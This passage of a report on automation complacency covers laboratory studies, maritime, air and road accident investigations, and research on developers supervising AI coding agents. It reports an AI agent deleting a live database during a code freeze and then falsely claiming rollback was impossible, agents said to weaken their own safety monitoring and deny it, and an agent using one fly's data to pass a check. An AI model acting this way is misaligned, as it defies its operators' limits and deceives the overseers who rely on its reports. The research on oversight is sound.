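Automating the *selection* of options, by contrast, reduced people's workload and improved their situation awareness, though it improved performance only slightly. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the passive-processing explanation, in which people understand less whenever a computer chooses for them. With less to do, they may have had more attention to follow the situation. In a job with competing tasks, they might have spent that attention elsewhere, as Parasuraman's participants apparently did.

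### The trade-off between routine work and failure

Individual experiments of this kind are small, and their results vary. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at any stage, or if it took over later stages, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing information.

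The experiments measured performance in too many ways for a simple average, so the researchers used rankings. Within each study, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by how well people did, then compared the two orders with a statistic called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a study compares three systems, and performance after a failure gets worse with each increase in automation. The more automated system does worse in all three pairs, so τ is −1. If it does better in one pair, τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

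Across the studies, more automation tended to go with better routine performance (average τ = +0.51) but worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). It also tended to go with lower workload (−0.24) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). But only five of the 11 studies that measured awareness found a loss, while four found no effect and two found an improvement.

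The trade-off became known as the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the name with a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

The trade-off looked sharpest in six studies that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also recommends or chooses an action. The averages in these studies were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. An AI agent that decides which files to delete clearly belongs to the second kind of automation. But the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the overall results and not all six studies tested a breakdown.

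The researchers ranked one system above another only if the original study had found a statistically significant difference, and they ignored the size of that difference. The averages therefore show how consistently performance fell as automation increased, but not how much it fell.

A bigger doubt is that 14 of the 18 studies used students, and a fifteenth used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant.

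Eight crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During each scenario, a valve stuck open. The crews handled the fault about equally well with every degree of automation, and their workload didn't change in the way predicted. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

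Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, so results from one may not carry over to the other at all. They took the new results as further evidence that designers of complex systems should be cautious about the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automation didn't. The computerised procedures kept working, so crews never had to manage without them or deal with bad advice from them.
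- The awareness test asked crews how important various measurements were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between routine work and failure.

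The objection about the number of crews is serious. If the true difference between two degrees of automation were half a standard deviation, a simple comparison across eight crews would detect it only about a quarter of the time. It would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, about half the time. All four scenarios also involved a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another.

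A weakness in the awareness test might explain why awareness went up. Crews answered it after the scenario was over, when they may have worked out things they hadn't known while the valve was stuck. Low numbers can't easily explain the increase.

The first objection is a less convincing reason to set the study aside. Plant operators do need to notice broken valves while an automatic system is working normally, and it is useful to know that more help with procedures didn't obviously stop them from doing so. But the lumberjack effect describes a different situation, in which people depend on automation that suddenly stops or goes wrong.

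Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) answered each objection and kept their conclusion. They saw no reason to treat a null result as uninformative, and they suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. It may be, but a study of eight crews is too small to distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unsettled whether the effect applies to complex work. Laboratory experiments provide reasonably good evidence of a trade-off, but there is only poor evidence of how large it is among trained crews.

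### Students and trained operators

Researchers use students because they are available in larger numbers than licensed reactor operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a test facility that also works with beginners, and *Novices as models of expert operators* considers how well beginners can represent professionals. After its first three experiments there, the NRC decided to have formerly licensed operators complete a scenario in a full-scale simulator and in a simpler digital one, to check whether the earlier findings also held for these operators.

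Students are probably a good substitute for operators in experiments like the Clock Test, which need almost no knowledge. The wartime radar observers, who were trained and strongly motivated, showed the same decline. Substituting students works less well when the task depends on understanding. A licensed operator who sees two odd readings may know at once which pump has failed, while a student with an hour's training has to work it out or guess. Results about slow diagnosis, like those of Endsley and Kiris, may therefore overstate how slowly experts diagnose familiar faults.

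Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study flew automated aircraft for a living, as did most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment, some of whom were slow to notice a missing indicator. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias also affects teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Adding a second trained person therefore doesn't guarantee that somebody will check.

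Short experiments also make failures much more common than they are in real use. At the higher steady setting in Parasuraman's experiment, the automation missed 12 faults an hour. This gave participants many chances to learn that it was unreliable, and people in such experiments often miss the first failure but catch more of the later ones. An operator whose agent fails once in several months doesn't get these repeated chances to learn. A trained crew that knows its gauges well may exceed the 33% detection rate, but detection may fall below it for faults that nobody on the crew has ever seen.

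## Accident and incident reports

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Its satellite navigation had failed quietly about 33 hours earlier. The officers had apparently never seen it fail this way, because when it dropped out on earlier trips it had usually set off a loud alarm.

After an accident involving an automated agent, investigators can compare what the agent was doing with what its operators believed it was doing. The operators were trained and doing their real jobs, conditions that a laboratory can't fully reproduce. But investigators rely on recordings, wreckage and memory, and they usually investigate only when something has gone wrong.

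### A quiet failure on the *Royal Majesty*

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the voyage almost hour by hour. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. The navigator had tested the equipment and found nothing wrong. The autopilot followed a programmed route and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current.

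Less than an hour into the voyage, the GPS antenna cable began to separate from its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. By 1:12 p.m. the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from an earlier one and the ship's heading and speed since then. The estimate did not include sideways drift from wind and current, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship towards the shoals.

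The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers spent most of their watches. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

The receiver marked its estimated positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot. The autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, hadn't programmed it to read those marks, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or stop updating. Raytheon, the receiver's maker, had assumed other devices would check the marks. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites, and the map on the console looked the same as before.

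One safeguard remained. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if

distance between the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate > 200 metres

This check was useful while the receiver had a satellite signal. Once the receiver was also estimating the ship's position, both devices relied on the same compass and speed readings. If wind and current pushed the ship five miles west, both estimates would be wrong by the same five miles, and the distance between them would still be about zero.

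The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio stations on land, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33 hours, an average of about half a mile an hour. At that rate, the GPS and Loran-C positions would have been two miles apart after four hours. The two normally agreed to within a mile even near Bermuda, so an alarm set at two miles could have sounded more than a day before the grounding. Nobody had built such an alarm, because the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time.

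### What the officers believed

The officers knew that GPS sometimes failed. They called this "chopping" and recognised it because the map jumped around and the alarm usually went off. On this voyage neither happened. The officers had come to rely on the alarm, which was a backup, instead of the letters on the receiver, which were the primary sign of its condition. The NTSB describes this as an inversion of primary and backup.

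All the watch officers said they knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, and all said they hadn't seen the letters. Yet they plotted the ship's position every hour, about 30 times in all, apparently by reading the coordinates off the same small screen that displayed the letters.

The master (the ship's captain) required these hourly plots as a check, but they couldn't work as one because the officers were copying GPS positions onto a paper chart. The chart agreed with the console's map, so anyone comparing the two would have seen apparent confirmation.

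On the last evening, the officers had other evidence that didn't come from the GPS receiver.

| Time | Cue | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Radar showed a buoy where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles to the west. | He assumed it was the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. |
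| About 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. | The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. |
| 9:45 and 10:00 p.m. | The master asked whether the second buoy had come into view. It hadn't. | The second officer said he had seen it. |
| Soon after 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. | The second officer acknowledged the report, and the ship sailed through the water. |
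| 10:20 p.m. | The ship veered sharply and leaned to one side. | The second officer switched to manual steering. |

The second officer later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. He relied on the faulty GPS to dismiss the buoy's absence from the radar, which was evidence that the GPS was wrong. His false answer also reassured the master, who had visited the bridge twice that evening and seen on the map that the ship was within 200 metres of its route.

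When the master felt the ship lean, he ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship struck the shoal at 10:25, before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt. The damage and lost business cost about $7 million.

The master found the problem within a few minutes once he looked at something other than the map. The crew normally set the depth alarm to sound when less than three metres of water lay under the ship, but it was still at the zero setting they used in port. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

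Investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's training, the equipment's design and the second officer's failure to act. Attributing the accident to one man's carelessness would be unfair, since three other officers also missed the fault.

 Even so, none of the design faults forced him to report a buoy that he hadn't seen.

STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had suggested automating the supervision too as the next stage of development. The position alarm automated a small part of that supervision, but it failed along with the receiver it was supposed to check.

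### An abrupt handover on Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 knew immediately that their autopilot had stopped. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, describes the next four and a half minutes.

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people aboard. It was cruising at 35,000 feet near storm clouds. The captain had left for a scheduled rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The less experienced copilot was the pilot flying, the one responsible for handling the controls.

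At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with an audible warning, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, though the aircraft hadn't slowed. The flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

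The pilot flying said that he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he responded with large side-to-side control inputs while pulling the nose up. Within ten seconds he had raised it to 11 degrees, and the aircraft began to climb steeply. In a simulation that BEA investigators later ran without his inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled further, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

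Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. He was right, but neither pilot called for the Airbus procedure for this failure, which was to switch off the remaining automation and then set a known pitch and thrust that keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading.

The cockpit messages listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but none said that the measured speeds disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think that flying too fast was the main danger. Later, the pilot flying said he had the impression that they were going fast, and he reduced the thrust to idle.

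The other copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it continued for 54 seconds. He applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

Neither copilot mentioned the stall. The BEA offers several possible reasons. The warning had already sounded twice, briefly, and may have seemed false. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds. Guidance bars on the main display had vanished and reappeared, and they sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. He may also have believed that this aircraft couldn't stall, which was nearly true in the normal control mode but not in the mode then active.

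The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. At almost the same moment the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The computers treated the angle of the airflow as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without a valid angle there was no warning. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the angle became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped, so anyone relying on the alarm would have concluded that pulling up was the right response.

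The aircraft hit the ocean at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard.

This accident fits Bainbridge's worry about people who take over without recent practice much better than it fits complacency. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. Complacency is a poor explanation because both were awake and had been discussing the weather, and the speed readings had failed only seconds before the autopilot disconnected. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds, but by then the aircraft was climbing and the pilots no longer knew which readings to trust.

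### Asiana 214 and the Tempe crash

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The pilot flying had expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, to maintain the plane's speed. But he had pulled the thrust back to idle to correct an unexpected climb, and in the mode he had selected, this left the autothrottle on "hold", so it no longer controlled the speed.

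The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traces the pilot flying's mistake to his faulty mental model of the automation. It was a mode error like those Sarter and Woods studied in other pilots, but it became dangerous only because the crew didn't notice the falling speed in time. Flight Safety Foundation reports that investigators considered this failure to detect the error important for understanding the accident. The captain supervising the pilot flying was on his first flight as an instructor.

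Asiana accepted that the crew should have monitored the speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. According to KQED, American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem with the autothrottle. The NTSB identified the crew's mistakes as the main cause, and listed the system's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. Both accounts can be true, because a better design would have prevented the error even though the crew could have caught it by checking the speed.

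On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had an operator at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the impact.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict in time that she would cross the car's path. It sounded an alert for the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and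 doing too little to counter their complacency.

### A deleted database

No public agency has investigated the best-known accident with an AI coding agent. The account of it comes from the customer, the company's chief executive and the agent's messages.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and posting about the project on X. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

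When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had ignored his instructions, that the deletion was a catastrophic failure, and that it had "panicked". Panic is a weak explanation, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of what caused it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version, but he tried the rollback and it worked.

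Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company had backups and announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Software would enforce both of these limits, whereas Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that depended on the agent obeying it.

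The agent made the unusual error of overstating the damage. An agent that reports success after a failure gives its operator false confidence, but this agent's report implied that Lemkin had less control than he did. If he had believed it, he might have started rebuilding data that he could have restored in minutes.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied it.

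### Silent breakdowns and abrupt handovers

The cases differ most in how the people in charge found out that something was wrong.

| Case | How the breakdown appeared | What the people in charge believed | When they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | Silently, apart from a one-second chirp and small letters in another room | The ship was on course | About 33 hours later, five minutes before the grounding |
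| Air France 447 | As an abrupt handover with many alarms | They had lost their speed readings, and possibly were flying too fast | The handover at once, the stall never |
| Asiana 214 | As a change of mode that the pilot caused without realising it | The autothrottle would maintain the speed | When the aircraft was already too low and slow |
| Tempe | Silently, until an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Unknown, but the operator was not watching the road | About one second before impact at the earliest |
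| Replit | As a deletion during a freeze, followed by a false report about recovery | The freeze would hold, and later that the data might be lost for good | After the deletion |

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* stayed confident almost until the ship ran aground. It is less obvious whether they had lost actual control, because they could still steer the ship and had a working Loran-C receiver on board. But control requires noticing that something is wrong, and with their habits, the officers weren't going to notice. In practice, they lost control of the ship's course early on the first afternoon, and they could have regained it at any time in the next day and a half by comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions.

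On Air France 447, the pilot flying lost confidence much faster. About a minute and a half after the handover, he said he had no control of the aircraft at all. His feeling was accurate but didn't help him, because he didn't know what he was doing wrong.

These two accidents call for different remedies. A loud, continuous GPS alarm would probably have prevented the grounding. The Air France pilots already had more alarms than they could interpret, and another might have made matters worse. They needed a message that identified the failure, and practice in responding to it.

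An abrupt handover can also hide a silent change. The Air France pilots heard the autopilot disconnect, but the loss of stall protection appeared as one message among several. Although the other copilot read it aloud, the pilot flying may never have understood what it meant.

### Lapses that end harmlessly

An accident report can show that operators skipped a check, but not how often operators skip the same check and nothing happens. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* said that he didn't normally use Loran-C to verify the GPS position, and the ship had relied mainly on GPS for three years. Skipping the check had presumably been harmless on many voyages, which would have made it seem safe.

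The BEA studied 13 other flights in which Airbus A330s or similar A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on every flight, and the stall warning sounded on nine. Investigators found no sign that any crew had applied the official procedure, and four crews didn't correctly identify the problem. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within the limits of safe flight.

So failing to use the procedure can't explain the Air France accident by itself. The crews who safely handled the loss of airspeed readings mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended, and waited for the readings to return. Air France 447 instead climbed steeply. In 2003, both pilots of a TAM aircraft also pulled the nose up after their speed probes iced over, but they pushed it down in response to the stall warnings, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

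Thirteen safe flights are weak evidence of how dangerous such a failure is. If one in 20 such failures ended in a crash, the chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row would be 0.95¹³, or about 51%. If one in five did, the chance would be about 5%. The sample is also biased, because the investigators chose flights with crew reports and recorded data and left out several other known events for lack of information.

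Unreported cases are an even bigger problem with AI agents. Lemkin's story spread because he lost a live database and described it in public. Nobody knows how many agents ignored a code freeze that week and changed something trivial, or how many operators never found out.

### Hindsight and memory

The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* encountered the red lights and the missing buoy one at a time over about two hours, while a detailed map in front of him showed the ship on course. They look like obvious warnings once readers know that the ship was heading for a shoal. The chief officer's mistake is even easier to understand, because the wrong buoy happened to appear at about the time, direction and distance at which he expected the right one.

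The NTSB allowed for this in one instance. Fishermen had radioed a cruise ship in the area that evening, giving a position almost 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was. The investigators thought it reasonable that he didn't respond, because the call didn't sound urgent and came during a conversation in Portuguese. They were stricter about the lights and the buoy, which is fair, since any officer approaching land should follow up on a missing buoy.

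BEA investigators guarded against hindsight more systematically by asking whether another crew in the same position would probably have responded the same way. Records of similar flights suggested that many crews would also have overlooked the procedure and doubted the stall warning. The question is less useful for the long climb, because the other flights had no such climb and the investigators could only list possible explanations for it.

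Accident reports also rely on witnesses' memories, which can be wrong. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. At the ship's average rate of drift, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. He may have misread the receiver, remembered another day or described what he usually did. Pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment remembered cues that had not been there, so he was not necessarily lying.

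### Would closer monitoring have been enough?

Investigators often conclude that somebody should have monitored more closely, but that would have helped in only some of these cases.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed to look less at the console's map and more at the Loran-C receiver, the depth reading and the sea. The master checked the map repeatedly, but it looked right even though it was wrong, so watching the console longer would not have helped.

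On Air France 447, the speed readings failed almost at the moment the autopilot disconnected, so closer monitoring before then couldn't have saved the aircraft. Closer attention to its pitch afterwards might have saved it. On Asiana 214, a pilot who watched the airspeed could have seen the problem developing and climbed away sooner.

The Tempe case depends on how early an attentive operator would have seen Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was roughly 110 metres away when its sensors first detected her. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is:

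20 × 1.5 + 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 59 metres

An operator who recognised the danger at least three seconds before impact could therefore have stopped in time. In the dark, a person might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors detected her, but even late braking would have reduced the impact speed.

Watching the Replit agent would probably not have prevented the deletion, because a single command can erase a database before a person can finish reading the command. Lemkin got his data back because a backup existed and he tried it despite what the agent had told him.

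## Studies of people who supervise AI agents at work

Jason Lemkin publicly described how his agent had deleted a database. Most people who supervise AI agents have no such incident to report, so researchers have to interview them, watch them work or study the records they leave. Nearly everyone studied so far is a software developer, because developers adopted agents first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for almost half of the actions agents take through the company's public API.

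### Before, during and after the agent runs

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked for the researchers' own employer, Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to talk.

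The developers described four forms of oversight. They set limits before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it, sometimes monitored it as it ran, and reviewed what it had produced. The researchers warn that this sequence partly reflects their own questions, because they asked what people did before, during and after a run.

Interviews like these are a good way to learn why people work as they do, which logs don't record. But they can't show how many faults people miss, and neither can the Reddit posts about agents' failures.

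Several developers felt they had little control over how an agent worked, even though settings were available. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode and had hardly looked at the options. Most relied on the prompt for each task and made little use of standing instructions, though the more experienced developers considered them important. A developer who hasn't opened the settings may have more control than she feels she has. But one participant used an agent that another team had installed and configured, and was probably right to feel they had little say.

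Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and they noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Catching a mistake early didn't always help. One developer found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped monitoring because they had divided their work into small tasks that finished quickly. If so, this was reasonable, because a developer who reviews a two-minute job before using the result loses little by not watching it. Not watching is riskier for longer jobs, and the longest ones have grown longer. Anthropic found that half of all turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted less than about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working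 until it stops. But the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and asked them about their work. The developers shared their screens for about 40 minutes while they used agents on their own projects, then drew diagrams of how they supervised them. The researchers compared these diagrams with Thomas Sheridan's older scheme for supervising autopilots and industrial robots, in which a person plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns.

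The developers' diagrams included a stage they called waiting, which Sheridan's scheme lacks, when the agent keeps working and the developer does something else. One participant planned the next job during these periods, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Many moved back and forth between waiting and monitoring, so the same person could go from being on the loop to being out of the loop within minutes.

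Participants had seen Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced them. They were also thinking aloud in front of researchers, and probably monitored more than they would have alone. Both conditions should have made a separate waiting stage less likely to appear, so its appearance is fairly convincing evidence for it.

Park and colleagues then studied 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In the first 30, they marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring. People may write more about reviewing, but the difference is consistent with the interviews.

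Developers' worries about coding agents are hard to reconcile with how rarely many want the agents to check in. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey is better evidence that these worries exist than of how common they are, because even in a random sample of this size, 13 out of 21 would be compatible with anything from about 40% to 80% of all such users.

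### Shortcuts in review

Developers who don't monitor an agent as it works have to rely more on reviewing its code afterwards, which they find hard because they didn't write it. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study spent quite a while working out where to change a font size. When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, it may also change other parts of the program, so she has to read everything again.

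Some developers still read every line, especially of code that colleagues depended on. Others were content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. The researchers identified four shortcuts that fell between these extremes.

Many developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. They had often put a lot of effort into the plan, and it was much shorter than the code. But a plan shows only what the agent was going to do, so developers couldn't tell from it whether the agent had done something else.

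Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, though several recognised that this shortcut was only as reliable as the tests. One argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designers wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. That is true, but such a guarantee would be very hard to give. A test written by the operator of the file agent would probably overlook the tax records, just as her instruction did.

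The third shortcut was to skim summaries, file names or diagrams for anything odd. The fourth was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided that it "looked legit", and released it. This review was weak because a newcomer to a language can't recognise many of its typical mistakes.

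Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched. A match is much weaker evidence that the answer is right if both agents misread the prompt in the same way, so some Reddit users in Park and colleagues' study chose reviewing agents from different companies. Others had one agent criticise another's work and send it back until the reviewing agent found nothing wrong, so that the developer saw only the final version.

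Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts aren't lazy, because agents produce more than people can fully check and developers have to settle for review that is good enough. That seems right, but nobody compared the developers' judgements with the code itself, so we can't tell from the interviews whether their reviews *were* good enough. The participants were also heavy users at well-funded companies, where the cost of running an agent again hardly mattered.

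### One fly in place of the group

Data & Society's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how a result can pass review even though the agent used the wrong method to get it. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give ordinary research tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex and examine how well the agents do them.

In one task, an agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies and work out how their speed changed when a light came on. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's figures were close enough to the right answer to pass. But when the team reconstructed its procedure, they found that it had used only one fly, which happened to be close to the group average.

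Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second. The correct average is 6, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also gets 6. With any other fly, it would be wrong by at least 2. If the test allows an error of 1, this bad method passes with one of the five flies, and a scientist who trusts the agent after it passes may well get a wrong answer from the next video.

Another fault was harder to see. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. Each label then describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement, but the program reports no error and the graphs look plausible. The lead researcher's quick check was to plot the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. This would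 expose badly scrambled data but would miss a one-frame shift, because the legs would still alternate.

The team examined the agents' outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching them work. They had designed the tasks and knew the answers. Few operators have that advantage, or the time to read the logs. Data & Society describes a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

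### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Usage logs cover far more people than interviews do and don't depend on memory. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of usage logs that showed how people's supervision of Claude Code varied with experience. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

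Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, and they may have a better sense of when that is necessary.

The same figures are also consistent with growing complacency. Experienced users skipped one kind of check in many of their sessions, and still let 91% of turns run without interruption. The Decoder, a news site, reported that they "don't intervene much more often".

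The rise in interruptions may not even show that anyone became more watchful. A user who approves every step can stop a bad action by refusing permission, while a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they don't, however experienced they are, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. The overall rates would then be:

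New users: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 21% = 5%

Experienced users: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 21% = 9%

This reproduces the whole increase just by moving more sessions to automatic approval. The 1% and 21% are invented, but Anthropic could check them by reporting interruptions separately for each kind of session.

People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with faults. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, some users stepped in because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. In 32% of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

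To distinguish between the two interpretations, researchers need to know which turns contained a serious fault. The table shows invented results for 1,000 turns, 60 of which contained one.

| | Turns interrupted | Faulty turns interrupted | Share of faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 50 | 30 | 50% |
| Experienced users, if they aim better | 90 | 54 | 90% |
| Experienced users, if they are complacent | 90 | 15 | 25% |

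Anthropic published the equivalent of the first column. Filling in the other two would require someone to check a sample of turns for faults, including turns that nobody interrupted, or to plant faults, as one controlled test has done with dangerous commands. Following the same people over time would also help. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within about five months was using the agent around five times a day, and these heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

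Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so this looks more like justified trust than complacency. Here too, though, the figures don't cover what happened to the faults that remained.

Another weakness of logs is that, to protect privacy, Claude itself sorts the interactions into categories and researchers see only the totals. In describing a pilot project that gave outside researchers access to such data, Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that the errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. One of the outside groups, from Stanford University, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, but a person who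 gives all the instructions can still fail to notice that the agent has disobeyed one.

The February figures already describe an earlier version of the product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, people on several of its plans now start with an automatic alternative to manual approval, so choosing automatic approval is now weaker evidence of a user's trust.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

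Code review offers a longer record of individual people's decisions. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people can approve, send back or comment on changes that agents propose. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 such reviews from a seven-month period in 2025. The 400 reviewers had each completed at least ten reviews.

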